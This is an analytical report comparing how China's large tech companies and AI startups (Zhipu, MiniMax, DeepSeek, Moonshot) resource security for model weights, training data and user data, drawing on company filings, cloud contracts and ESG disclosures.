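# Security Resources at China's Large Technology Companies and AI Startups

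## The companies compared and what counts as security resourcing

Most of China's best-known AI models come from eight developers. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu build theirs inside much larger internet businesses that also run public clouds, which rent computing power to outside customers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax are startups whose main business is AI models. Security resourcing means the people, money, tools and management authority that a company devotes to protecting its systems, data and models from intruders and insiders.

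Observers of the Western industry often assume that an AI developer inside a large technology company has better security than an independent one, because it can use teams and tools that the parent company built for older products. This assumption is harder to check in China, because no known public source gives comparable security budgets or headcounts for all eight companies. Any comparison therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, and it helps to decide first what counts as evidence.

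### Eight developers

The staff and financial figures below come from company filings: Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026), Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026), Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot are private and publish no annual accounts. A dash means the figure is missing, not that it is small.

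| Developer | Main models | Ownership | Own public cloud | Staff | Revenue | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Shares trade in New York and Hong Kong | Yes | 131,462 (31 March 2026) | RMB1,023.7bn (year to 31 March 2026) | RMB66.5bn (year to 31 March 2026) |
| Tencent | HY (Hunyuan) | Shares trade in Hong Kong | Yes | – | RMB751.8bn (2025) | Part of RMB136.1bn in general and administrative expenses (2025) |
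| ByteDance | Doubao | Private | Yes | – | – | – |
| Baidu | ERNIE | Shares trade in New York and Hong Kong | Yes | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Private; the fund High-Flyer backs it | No | – | – | – |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Private | No | – | – | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | Shares trade in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026 | No | 981 (30 June 2026) | RMB953.9m (first half of 2026) | RMB2,131.2m (first half of 2026) |
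| MiniMax | M3, Hailuo | Shares trade in Hong Kong since 9 January 2026 | No | 568 (30 June 2026) | US$116.6m (first half of 2026) | US$296.9m (first half of 2026) |

The two listed startups are growing so quickly that their 2025 figures are already misleading. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was RMB724.3m, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, and the company passed that sum in the first six months of 2026. MiniMax also passed its 2025 revenue in those six months, having earned US$79.0m in 2025 according to its *Annual Report 2025*. By August 2026 Zhipu's annualised revenue had reached US$1.6bn, as the business outlet Caixin reported in *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026).

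Total headcount needs even more caution as a measure of security resources. Alibaba's 131,462 employees work on everything from grocery retail to chip design. The group's full-time staff fell from 204,891 in March 2024 to 124,320 a year later, and in that time it sold the retailer Sun Art and most of Intime, another retailer. Sales like these can change total headcount without affecting the security team.

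The size of a company also doesn't match the size of its AI business. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, a newsletter's reading of the two startups' listing prospectuses, reproduces 2024 market shares for large language models in China. Zhipu held 6.6%, Alibaba 6.4% and Baidu 4.7%. These figures come from Zhipu's own prospectus and predate the upheaval that DeepSeek caused in early 2025. By these figures, Zhipu, with about a thousand people, sold about as much in this market as Alibaba did.

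### What an AI developer protects

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A thief gains less if the developer has already released the weights, as Chinese developers often do. Zhipu offers weights of its GLM models for download, and MiniMax released its video model H3 with open weights in the summer of 2026. Theft of such a model matters mainly before its release. After that, the main concern is tampering, because someone could pass off an altered copy as the original.

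Training code, data and practice tasks can be worth stealing even when a model's weights are public, because a rival with only the weights would still lack most of what was used to train the model. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 with the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2 and changed only the scale of the later training. The share of tasks completed in the company's own coding evaluation rose by more than half.

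User data includes the source code that programmers send to a coding assistant and the conversations people have with a companion app. MiniMax runs a companion app called Talkie (Xingye in China), which had about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, according to ChinaTalk. A leak from the app would expose very personal conversations.

Finally, availability means keeping the service running when attackers flood it with traffic or break in. This became a much larger concern for Zhipu within a year, as access to its models over the internet rose from 15.2% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 86.5% in the first half of 2026. Unlike customers who run a model on their own machines, those who use it over the internet can't keep working through an outage at Zhipu.

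Some related work falls outside the definition. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a company's "security" staff may be people who filter forbidden content or stop users from coaxing a model into harmful answers. That work protects the public, or the company's standing with regulators, but does little to keep intruders away from the model's weights. The definition also excludes security work done for others. Zhipu uses its models to find flaws in other people's software, and the large companies sell security products through their clouds. This work is evidence of skill, and the same specialists may also defend their employer, but it does not show how strong the company's own defences are.

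### Inputs, outcomes and a testable question

Input measures are evidence of a company's security spending or staffing, such as its number of full-time security employees. Outcome measures are evidence of how well its protection worked, such as how many days the company took to fix a flaw after a researcher reported it.

Inputs are direct evidence of resources, but companies seldom publish them, and a large team can be badly led or busy with other work. Outcomes are closer to what users care about, but they also depend on luck and on who chooses to attack. A company that monitors its systems poorly may look safer than it is because it fails to notice intruders. Neither kind of evidence is enough alone, and a finding deserves more confidence when both support it.

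The resource gap is the difference in security resourcing between AI developers inside large companies and independent ones. If the gap exists in China, it should be visible from outside in several ways. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu should employ more security staff and spend more on security than the four startups. They should have more specialised teams, such as a group dedicated to attacking the company's own cloud to find weaknesses. They should respond faster when an outsider reports a flaw. Relative to their exposure, meaning the number of users and systems an attacker could reach, they should also suffer fewer basic failures, such as a database open to the internet without a password.

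Some of these predictions are stronger tests than others. If Alibaba assigned just 0.75% of its employees to security, that team would be as large as Zhipu's entire workforce, so finding that Alibaba has the larger security team would prove little. The predictions about response times and basic failures could more easily turn out false. It would count against the gap if a startup fixed flaws as quickly as Tencent, or if a large company's AI services had as many basic failures, relative to their exposure, as those of MiniMax or DeepSeek.

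### Why the two groups are not clean

DeepSeek is independent of the big internet companies, but it has something like a parent company in High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund it grew out of. High-Flyer trades by computer model and still backs DeepSeek. It has no public cloud, but as a trading firm it has strong reasons to guard its code and data, and it may share machines, staff or habits with DeepSeek. Zhipu grew from the work of a research group at Tsinghua University, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026).

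Some of the large companies also own stakes in the startups. ChinaTalk found in the prospectuses that Tencent is an investor in Zhipu, and that subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba were among MiniMax's major investors before it went public. Alibaba has also invested in Moonshot. A stake gives a startup cash and perhaps advice, but it does not by itself mean that the investor's security engineers work on the startup's systems. The startup has a reason to keep them out, since the investor also sells competing models.

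Technical ties probably matter more than shareholdings. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, and Zhipu's five largest suppliers in 2025 were all cloud providers, so other companies secure some of the infrastructure both startups depend on. Large companies' engineers also help protect some services built on a startup's model. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent integrated Zhipu's GLM-5 within 24 hours of its release, according to Zhipu.

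Zhipu is a startup, but it is no longer short of money. In July 2026 it raised about HK$31.4bn by selling new shares, as Li Jia reported in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (2026). That would pay for roughly six years of research at the rate it was spending in early 2026. MiniMax held US$1.3bn in cash and similar assets at the end of June. If either company under-resources security from now on, the reason is more likely to be its priorities, or the time it takes to hire and organise people, than a lack of money. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish too little for a similar judgement.

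### Absolute and relative resources

Dividing totals by a measure of company size, such as headcount, can reverse a comparison. Alibaba, for example, spent about US$9.6bn on product development in the year to March 2026, while MiniMax spent US$297m on research in half a year. But Alibaba spent about US$73,000 per employee over that year, while in six months MiniMax spent US$523,000 per employee and Zhipu about US$323,000.

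The startups' higher research spending per employee does not mean that their engineers are many times better equipped. Alibaba's headcount includes many employees who don't work in technology, and the startups spend most of their research money on computing. Zhipu's pay for all staff, in every department, came to RMB482.1m in the first half of 2026, less than a quarter of its research spending, and the proportion at MiniMax was about the same. Security spending per employee would have similar faults. It is useful mainly as a sign of priority, because it shows whether a small company devotes an unusually large share of its people to security.

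Dividing security resources by the number of users accounts for how many people a failure could hurt. Tencent's messaging service, Weixin (WeChat outside China), had 1,418 million monthly users at the end of 2025. ByteDance's Doubao had over 382 million in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). Zhipu's platform had 7.4 million business and developer users in August 2026. If, hypothetically, Tencent had 1,000 people protecting Weixin and Zhipu had ten protecting its platform, Tencent's team would be a hundred times larger, but each member would protect 1.4 million users, about twice as many as each member of Zhipu's. Published user numbers do not allow a much more precise comparison. MiniMax's figure of 236 million, for instance, counts everyone it had ever served by the end of 2025, and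 a developer who sends company code to Zhipu has more at stake than someone who asks Doubao for a recipe.

Exposure can also change much faster than staffing. The amount of text Zhipu's platform processes grew more than fortyfold between the start of 2026 and the end of August, while the company's permanent staff fell from 1,094 to 981 over the first half of the year. AI may have taken over some of the departed staff's work, since Zhipu reports that it now does most of the company's routine coding. But a security team that was adequate in January could have been badly stretched by the summer even if it stayed the same size.

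Resources per system protected would be the most useful ratio for the question about AI developers, but it is the hardest to obtain. Besides Qwen, Alibaba has to defend online shops, a food delivery network, a mapping service and a cloud business with RMB158.1bn in annual revenue. An engineer who hunts for fraud on its shopping sites adds to the group's security headcount but does not protect Qwen's weights. Other work, such as a well-built login system or round-the-clock network monitoring, can protect the AI developers along with the rest of the company. The advantage of belonging to a large company depends on how much of the central security operation reaches the AI unit, and on whether its managers have the authority to make researchers follow the rules.

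## Fixed security costs and what startups rent from cloud providers

One reason to expect better security at large companies is that some security work costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A company a hundred times bigger can spread this fixed cost over a hundred times as many employees and products. Cloud computing complicates the argument, because a startup that rents its machines also helps pay for the cloud provider's security staff.

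### Work that needs a minimum number of people

Round-the-clock monitoring requires a minimum number of staff, because someone has to notice if an engineer's account is copying very large files at three in the morning and decide whether to cut it off. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so keeping one post filled at all times takes 4.2 people. If each person is away for five weeks a year through leave, illness and training, that rises to about 4.6.

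A single analyst can spend a whole shift on one serious alert while others pile up, so a cautious company would keep two people on duty around the clock. That would take 8.4 people before allowing for leave, or 1.5% of MiniMax's 568 employees. The same team would be 0.007% of Tencent's workforce, which Jiemian's *Tencent's profit jumps nearly 20% in Q3* put at 115,076 on 30 September 2025. The team is hypothetical, and these figures don't show how either company actually staffs its monitoring.

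The burden on a startup changes quickly as it grows. MiniMax had 415 full-time employees at the end of 2025, and filling the two posts would have taken 8.4 people, or 2.0% of its staff. Technical staff may be a fairer comparison, since a monitoring team has to come from a similar pool. In its draft listing prospectus of December 2025, MiniMax put its research and development team at around 300 people, of which 8.4 would be 2.8%.

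The same posts look much cheaper when measured in money. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports a pay bill of US$68.9m including shares, or roughly US$243,000 a year for each employee. At that average, 8.4 people would cost about US$2.0m a year, a third of 1% of what MiniMax was spending on research. In 2023 the company spent US$70.0m on research and had only US$3.5m in revenue, so the same US$2.0m would have been nearly 3% of the research budget and more than half of revenue. The fixed-cost argument was therefore much stronger for MiniMax in 2023 than it is now.

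Incident response begins when monitoring finds an intruder. Staff have to close the way in, work out what the intruder copied and restore the affected systems without destroying the evidence. There may be no incidents for months, then a week in which five people are too few. A company with hundreds of products can keep a permanent team busy because at least one product usually has a problem. A startup has to pull engineers away from other work or pay an outside firm to be on call. Its engineers know the systems well but may have no practice in tracing an intrusion.

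Internal attack testing means employing people to break into the company's own systems before attackers do. It requires several specialists, since someone who is good at attacking web applications may know little about cloud accounts or tricking staff into giving up a password. A small company can instead buy a penetration test from an outside firm, which costs much less than a permanent team but examines the systems only as they are during the test. MiniMax released the language models M2, M2.1, M2-her, M2.5 and M3 within about nine months, from the last quarter of 2025 to the middle of 2026. An annual test would have come before or after most of those releases and any changes to servers and permissions they involved.

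AI tools could lower these minimums. In its 2025 annual report, MiniMax described internal AI agents that supported nearly 90% of its employees in work that included software development and operations management. Similar agents could sort alerts overnight and wake a person only for the few that matter. A company would still want someone on call with the authority to shut down a service that customers are paying for, and one person can't cover every night for long. So automation would probably replace some of the night shift with several people who take turns being on call.

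### Why a larger team may protect AI no better

Large companies also have more to defend. In the third quarter of 2026 Tencent earned RMB66.5bn from games at home and abroad, RMB31.8bn from social networks, RMB43.0bn from marketing services and RMB63.7bn from financial technology and business services, according to its *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026). Each of these businesses attracts a different kind of attacker. Tencent also has several AI products to defend, including the Hy models, the Yuanbao chatbot and the workplace product WorkBuddy.

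Tencent's broader business gives it more to monitor, but it probably keeps most of its advantage in monitoring costs. To devote the same 1.5% of its staff to round-the-clock monitoring as MiniMax does in the staffing example, Tencent would have to assign about 1,700 people, enough to fill some 400 posts at all times. A company that runs payments, games and a messaging service with over a billion users could plausibly need dozens of posts, but 400 seems unlikely because one analyst can watch many systems if they all send their records to the same place.

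Rapid expansion is a more serious problem. Tencent's capital spending, which covers computer equipment and data centres as well as land and offices, rose from RMB13.0bn in the third quarter of 2025 to RMB81.4bn a year later. Over the same period, its general and administrative expenses, excluding research, rose by 2%, which Tencent attributed to controlling spending unrelated to AI. Security engineers might count as research staff, but if the central security team counts as overhead, the equipment it has to protect is growing many times faster than its budget.

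A large company's AI team may also work outside the security controls that apply to the rest of the company. Researchers want quick access to data, freedom to install new software and as many chips as they can get, and a parent company that wants fast results may let them run their own machines and accounts. The central monitoring team then sees little of what happens on those systems, and could miss the theft of a model even if it employed hundreds of people.

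Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China*, a newsletter article, offers a little evidence on how closely AI work stays within the group. Based on a month of conversations in 2026 with AI founders and people in cloud companies and the public sector, it reports that large companies generally encourage their employees to use the group's own models and cloud, so that Alibaba's staff use Alibaba Cloud and Baidu's use Baidu's. That would at least put the work on machines the group's security staff already know. But encouragement doesn't guarantee that employees comply, and the conversations were about using AI at work, so companies may handle the training of new models differently.

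Tencent owns a cloud but still relies on overseas data centres for some of its AI work. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on Tencent's results call of 18 November, describes a new US rule that limits how much computing power these data centres may supply to Chinese companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau (Liu Chiping), said on the call that the rule affects the training of Hunyuan and that the next version will take longer. This implies that Tencent was using such data centres, or at least planning to use them. Some of its most valuable training may therefore depend on another company's guards and network engineers, as a startup's does.

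Specialists who stop payment fraud or cheating in games add little protection for model weights. Their successes show up quickly in the company's accounts, whereas the theft of a model might never be discovered. Managers therefore have a reason to assign the next recruit to payments even when the AI team has the greater need. In an emergency, however, a large company can move these specialists to the AI team for a week, an option startups lack.

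### Who secures a model on a rented cluster

A cloud provider spreads fixed security costs across its customers, much as a large company spreads them across its products. MiniMax's payments to Alibaba Cloud in 2025 equaled about 0.3% of the cloud business's annual revenue, so other customers pay for nearly all of the guards, network engineers and monitoring staff that MiniMax benefits from. The provider also has a commercial reason to do this work well, since a serious break-in could drive customers to a competitor.

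Under the shared responsibility model, the cloud provider protects the infrastructure and the customer protects what it runs there. The boundary depends on the contract and the service. A customer that rents bare servers has to maintain nearly all the software on them, while one that uses a ready-made training service leaves more of that work to the provider.

The cloud provider controls who enters its data centers, vets the technicians, maintains the network and destroys worn-out disks so that nobody can recover data from them. It also runs the software that separates its customers, so that one company can't read another's files or memory through hardware they share. A startup can do little of this itself and has few ways to check that the provider does it properly.

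Next, the startup opens an account. The provider supplies the login system and usually offers extra protection, such as a code from a phone. The startup decides who becomes an administrator and whether administrators have to use the code. This decision matters because a thief with an administrator's password looks like the administrator to the provider's systems and can copy data without breaking through any of the provider's defences.

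The startup then uploads its code and training data. The provider keeps the files available and offers to encrypt them, while the startup chooses who may open each folder and who holds the encryption keys. If an engineer makes a folder public by mistake, anyone on the internet can download its contents, because the storage system follows the customer's settings. The provider may warn the startup about risky settings, but someone at the startup has to read the warnings.

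During training, the cluster regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't wipe out weeks of work. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much as the finished weights. Researchers often move checkpoints to other machines for testing. The startup has to keep track of them, limit who can download them and delete those it no longer needs. It also has to update the open-source packages its engineers install, because a flaw or hidden malicious code in one can give an attacker the same access as the training program.

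Once the model is ready, the startup connects it to an app or to a service that other companies' programs can use. It then has databases of user conversations to protect, and it issues keys, which are long passwords that let customers' programs call the model. The cloud provider can help absorb a flood of hostile traffic, but the startup is still responsible for securing the databases and cancelling leaked keys. DeepSeek failed in this responsibility when it left a database open to the internet.

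A startup must manage staff access continually, because the cloud provider doesn't know when a researcher has resigned or an intern still has permissions from an old project. The startup has to close the researcher's account and remove the intern's old permissions itself. In a company of a few hundred people, this takes more discipline than money, but discipline tends to slip when headcount grows by a third in six months, as MiniMax's did in early 2026.

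A startup can also pay a cloud provider or a specialist firm to monitor the systems it is responsible for securing. One employee working office hours covers 40 of the week's 168 hours. If an outside team covers the other 128 and calls someone when necessary, the startup can manage with one analyst and a few engineers on call, instead of the 4.2 people needed to staff a single post around the clock. But outsiders don't know the company's habits, so they may be unable to tell whether a huge transfer of checkpoints at night is a theft or a scheduled backup.

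Renting therefore closes most of the gap in physical protection and in the basic network. If Alibaba's Qwen team and MiniMax train in the same provider's data centres, they share many of the same guards and the same hardware maintenance. Both teams still have to manage their own accounts, folders and keys, and both can make the same mistakes. The important difference is that Alibaba's managers can order Qwen's researchers to follow the group's rules and can send in specialists to check. They can sell MiniMax the same tools, but they can't make its researchers use them.

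### What MiniMax and Zhipu rent

MiniMax calls its reliance on other companies' machines a "light-asset" strategy, according to ChinaTalk. It also pays outside companies for content moderation, digital marketing and data labelling. Labelling contractors may handle training data, so part of the company's security depends on people it doesn't employ.

Hong Kong's listing rules require MiniMax to publish yearly limits on its spending under a cloud contract with Alibaba. Alibaba indirectly owns about 11.36% of MiniMax, and the rules treat business with such a shareholder as a connected transaction. The two sides signed the contract, the Alibaba Cloud Services Agreement, on 29 December 2025, and it runs to the end of 2028. MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) proposed much higher limits in August.

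| Year | Spending with Alibaba Cloud (US$m) | Original cap (US$m) | Revised cap (US$m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.1 | – | – |
| 2024 | 10.0 | – | – |
| 2025 | 75.9 | – | – |
| 2026 | 75.6 (first half) | 115 | 300 |
| 2027 | – | 125 | 400 |
| 2028 | – | 135 | 500 |

The cap limits MiniMax's spending but doesn't commit the company to spend that much. The increase also needed approval from independent shareholders, who were due to vote on 15 September, according to MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). Even so, the proposal shows how much rented capacity the company expected to need. By the end of June, MiniMax had used 65.7% of its original limit for 2026.

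MiniMax gave growing investment in "cloud security and protection systems" as one reason for the higher caps, alongside computing power for training and data-centre services for running its models. This is direct evidence that the company buys security from its provider, or intends to buy more, but it doesn't show how much. MiniMax based the caps mainly on its expected research spending. Its Alibaba Cloud bill had equalled 30.0% of research expenses in 2025, and it had just raised money that would add about US$92.6m a month to spending on research and infrastructure. For 2027, it assumed the bill would grow about as fast as research expenses had in 2025.

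Even a tiny share of the contract could pay for a lot of protection. If MiniMax spent the full US$300m in 2026 and 1% of it went on security services, that would be US$3m, more than the yearly pay of the 8.4 people in the monitoring example. The 1% figure is hypothetical. The description of the agreement covers prices and spending limits, but not which company is responsible for which security tasks.

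Alibaba is only one of MiniMax's providers. ChinaTalk found eight suppliers of computing power in the prospectus, five of them Chinese, two based in Singapore and one incorporated in both countries. MiniMax's five largest suppliers accounted for 57.5% of its purchases in 2025, and the largest accounted for 23.3%. Using several clouds gives MiniMax bargaining power and keeps it running if one provider fails. It also adds to the security work MiniMax must do itself, because each cloud has its own accounts, permission settings and activity records, and an engineer who leaves may have access to several of them. A small security team has to understand all of these systems, whereas the Qwen team may need to know only Alibaba's.

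Zhipu moved towards renting over time. ChinaTalk noted that some of its largest purchases in 2022 and 2023 were from computing hardware suppliers, which suggests that Zhipu ran at least some machines itself before cloud companies filled its list of top suppliers. The disclosed cloud suppliers are all Chinese, and the list changes from year to year. Each change of provider requires moving data and models, setting up permissions again and making sure no copies remain with the old provider.

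Zhipu's customers also used to handle much of the security themselves. In 2025, 73.7% of its revenue came from running models on customers' own infrastructure, according to *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) by Wu, Denain and Ho of the research group Epoch AI. A bank that runs a model in its own building protects the servers and the conversations itself. By the first half of 2026, most of Zhipu's revenue came from access over the internet, and Zhipu and its cloud providers became responsible for that protection.

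### When the provider is also a competitor

Alibaba rents machines to MiniMax, competes with it through Qwen and owns part of it. Chen Yingjie, a managing director in Alibaba's strategic investment department, has been a non-executive director of MiniMax since March 2024. He previously served on the board of DBAPP Security, a Chinese cybersecurity company, so he may be better placed than most investors to ask about security. However, his role at MiniMax is limited to strategic advice.

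A cloud provider can tell from bills and usage records when a customer starts a large training run and how quickly demand for its models is growing. Reading the model weights would require deliberate abuse by the provider or by an employee with high-level access. Encryption protects stored files if the customer controls the keys, but ordinary chips have to work on decrypted data, so MiniMax has to trust whoever runs the machines while they process its data.

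Alibaba has good reasons not to betray that trust. Evidence of spying would drive away other cloud customers, and harm to MiniMax would reduce the value of Alibaba's stake. The filings contain no sign of misuse, but misuse would be unlikely to appear in them.

Business partners in China may still be slow to accept such assurances. Nearly everyone Sinocities spoke to about this said their company generally forbids staff to put private corporate data into cloud AI systems, whether Chinese or American. A manager at a leading cloud firm said that trust is low, that many contracts are "not seriously enforced" and that data leaks are a huge problem. These impressions come from a modest number of people, mostly users of AI rather than developers. If they are right, a contract with a provider protects a startup less than its wording suggests, and the startup needs stronger technical protection of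 its own, which is harder to arrange with a small security team.

The relationship could also improve MiniMax's security, because Alibaba buys access to MiniMax's models under a separate agreement. The August proposal raised the limit on those sales for 2026 from US$0.65m to US$7.5m, and the limit for 2028 to US$33.0m. Alibaba plans to use MiniMax's speech and language models in its own media services and software, so a leak at MiniMax could expose Alibaba's data. A buyer of that size can ask for tests and better controls before it sends sensitive material, but whether Alibaba does so isn't public.

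### Startups' own data centres

Several startups appear to be preparing to run some of their own infrastructure. Wu and colleagues, who examined vacancies at six Chinese developers in June 2026, found that MiniMax had advertised a job helping to build its own data centres and the systems that keep its core services reliable. DeepSeek advertised a data-centre role in Inner Mongolia. Moonshot was hiring people to buy data-centre capacity and, separately, to coordinate a mixture of public cloud and its own computing centres. It was also recruiting someone to buy cloud computing, so it evidently plans to keep renting.

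Job postings show only plans, which may shrink, and MiniMax's accounts suggest its own project is small or at an early stage. On 30 June 2026, a week after Wu and colleagues collected the postings, the company had no significant capital commitments and no detailed plans for major investments in capital assets. It may have been hiring designers before placing any orders, or it may intend to lease most of what it needs. In July, MiniMax raised money from new shares and convertible bonds and set aside about HK$12.7bn for AI infrastructure and model research, which made funding less of an obstacle. The proposed caps for Alibaba Cloud rise every year to 2028, which suggests that any data centre of MiniMax's own would add to its rented capacity rather than replace it.

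A startup that opens a data centre takes on duties that its cloud provider used to perform. It has to control entry to the building, vet the people who handle the machines, keep the chips' built-in software up to date and destroy old disks. It also has to defend the network and keep the site running through a power cut. Many of these tasks run day and night. If MiniMax added one round-the-clock post for physical security and another for technical operations to the two monitoring posts in the earlier example, the total would double to 16.8 people, or 3.0% of its staff in June 2026. A second site would need its own guards, so the cost would rise again even if the number of customers stayed the same.

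A startup can reduce its fixed security costs by placing its own servers in a building run by a specialist operator, who handles the doors and the power supply. The startup then has full control of the machines and their software without employing guards. Contractors can fill some of the other posts, though each contractor with access to the servers is one more person to check.

Owning the machines also has a security benefit. It keeps unreleased weights out of reach of a competitor's employees, and the startup no longer has to share hardware with other customers. A well-run private site could protect a valuable model better than a rented cluster does. The risk of running a private site is greatest in the first year or two, when the startup is still learning work that Alibaba and Tencent have done for a long time.

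Moonshot uses both rented and owned computing, so its staff would need the skills to secure both. They would have to protect the company's accounts and storage on the public cloud, its own servers, and the connection between them, since an intruder who got into one system could use it to reach the other.

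## What Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance disclose

Listed companies describe in their sustainability reports and annual filings who runs security, what staff have to do and who checks the work. These documents give some evidence of how capable the central security team is and whether its work reaches the AI developers. But neither Alibaba nor Tencent says in its descriptions of security work how many security staff it has or how much it spends on them.

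No rule requires these companies to disclose how many security staff they employ. Foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States file an annual report on Form 20-F. Under Item 16K of the form, they must describe how they manage cybersecurity risk, who oversees the work and whether any threat has seriously affected the business, but they can do this without giving a headcount. Hong Kong's stock exchange has a separate code for environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports, which covers security alongside subjects such as carbon emissions and labour rights.

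Alibaba and Baidu are listed in both the United States and Hong Kong, so they must follow both sets of disclosure rules, while Tencent must follow Hong Kong's. ByteDance is private and can mostly choose what it publishes about its security. Courts and regulators can disclose more, as in the case of an intern who interfered with ByteDance's model training, but an incident reveals little about staffing or reporting lines. Disclosures by Alibaba and Tencent also can't be used to infer what the other two do. For example, a security committee at Tencent is no evidence that Baidu has one or that ByteDance lacks one.

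### Tencent's committees and deadlines

Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* describes two security committees. Senior executives sit on the Information Security Decision-Making Committee, which plans strategy and allocates resources. Below it, the Security Technology Committee meets monthly to coordinate work between departments and takes important matters to the executives when it needs their support. On paper, the executives who allocate security resources are senior enough to overrule a product team.

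Joint task forces do the daily work, which Tencent describes as fighting "illicit and grey market activities", a phrase Chinese internet companies use for organised fraud, stolen accounts and similar trades. Much of this work protects payments and games rather than model weights. A separate committee of senior executives handles privacy, and the head of each product department is responsible for making sure the product follows the privacy rules.

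Tencent also sets deadlines for its security team. When someone breaks in, the team has 30 minutes to contain the damage. When attackers flood a service with traffic, it has three minutes to start responding and restoring the service. Tencent ranks flaws in its systems by their effect on the business, and promises to address critical ones within two hours and resolve standard ones within three days.

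These are commitments, but they suggest what resources Tencent has. An engineer asleep at home can't reliably begin restoring a service within three minutes, so Tencent must have automatic defences, staff on duty at all hours, or both. It uses AI to sort incidents and trigger emergency procedures. A startup with one engineer on call might fix a simple critical flaw in two hours, but would struggle to contain a night-time break-in within 30 minutes.

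Tencent doesn't explain when the 30 minutes start. If they start when an analyst confirms the break-in, the intruder may already have been inside for weeks. Even a prompt response could come too late to prevent the theft of a model. The weights of a very large model can be about one terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. For protecting weights, limits on who can download them and how fast data can leave the cluster probably matter more than response time.

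Ranking flaws by their business impact may also put AI teams at a disadvantage. A flaw in Weixin's payment system obviously threatens the business. A research cluster has no customers, so a similar flaw there might be ranked as standard even though the cluster holds an unreleased model. Fixing it could also require restarting machines during a training run, which gives researchers a reason to ask for a delay. Tencent does not explain in its description how it ranks flaws on such machines.

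### Alibaba's chain of command

According to Alibaba's Form 20-F for the year to March 2026, the board's Compliance and Risk Committee oversees cybersecurity (Alibaba, 2026). Below it is a risk management committee of senior managers from departments including legal, finance, security and technology. The head of the Security Department sits on this second committee, has more than ten years' experience in the field, and leads the specialists who detect and deal with incidents. Alibaba calls these specialists a dedicated team but does not disclose how many there are.

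An independent director chairs the board committee, and the managers report to it every quarter, according to Alibaba's *Standardizing Corporate Governance*, a page on the group's website. The managers' committee evaluates risk management in every business once a year, and the results count towards each team's performance assessment. A business that neglects security can therefore receive a lower assessment, although cybersecurity is only one of the risks the committee considers.

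Security specialists at Alibaba review the design of each new cloud product before development, including the barriers between customers, and can veto it, according to the group's sustainability report, *2026 阿里巴巴環境、社會和治理報告* (2026). Software scans the product for flaws during testing, and checks before release look for exposed passwords and overly broad permissions. A startup's founders might never give a small security team a veto. Alibaba doesn't report how often its specialists have used theirs, or whether they have a similar power over research projects that never become cloud products.

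Alibaba also tightened access to data during the year. Employees now receive standard sets of permissions based on their role, and requests for sensitive data need higher-level approval. An internal platform uses AI to spot unusual behaviour and open a repair ticket, which a person has to close. These controls would help against a researcher quietly copying a model if they cover checkpoints and training code, but Alibaba describes them in a chapter mostly about personal data.

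### Commitments and results

Most of what the two companies publish describes rules or counts activities. Very little of it measures how well the protection worked.

| Kind of evidence | Tencent (2025) | Alibaba (year to March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines for security incidents | 3 minutes to start restoring a flooded service; 30 minutes to contain a break-in | None given |
| Deadlines for flaws | 2 hours if critical; 3 days if standard | None given |
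| Required internal checks | Yearly tests of all information systems | Yearly security inspection of every business |
| Drills | Monthly exercises in cyber defence and restoring services | 9 cybersecurity drills |
| Training | More than 61,000 employees took part | All staff train and sit tests; 12 specialist training sessions |
| Measured performance | None given | Services back within minutes when a data-centre building lost its network |
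| Incidents | None with a material effect on operations | No major data leak |
| Security staff and budget | Not given | Not given |

Alibaba has procedures for grading incidents, handling them and assigning responsibility afterwards, and it may well have unpublished internal deadlines, so the blanks don't mean that it responds slowly. Tencent doesn't publish how often it meets its deadlines. A figure such as 95% of break-ins contained within 30 minutes would be an outcome measure. An outside firm gave Tencent's ESG report limited assurance, which is a lighter check than a full audit and doesn't establish that anyone timed the responses.

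The 61,000 people Tencent reports training equal about 53% of its workforce in September 2025. Every employee has to study the company's information security rules and pass a yearly test, so the 61,000 are probably those who took particular courses in security and privacy. At Alibaba, all employees passed the yearly exam on business conduct, which includes questions on cybersecurity and data security. The exam may spread the rules widely, but because everyone passes, the results can't show which employees would recognise a well-made fake login page.

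Alibaba also requires employees, interns and partner-company staff in technical posts to pass a yearly certification on security "red lines". This presumably covers the people who train Qwen, unless the group exempts its researchers. Including interns and partner-company staff matters because they can have the same access to a training cluster as permanent employees.

The numbers of drills are hard to compare because a drill might be anything from an afternoon's discussion to switching off machines. Alibaba counts nine cybersecurity drills and more than 2,800 emergency drills of all kinds. The most informative example is its test of two of its main data centres, in Zhangbei and Nantong. In earlier exercises, engineers had simulated a failure by redirecting traffic. This time they physically cut the network to a building, and services recovered within minutes. The test also exposed problems,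 which the group set out to fix.

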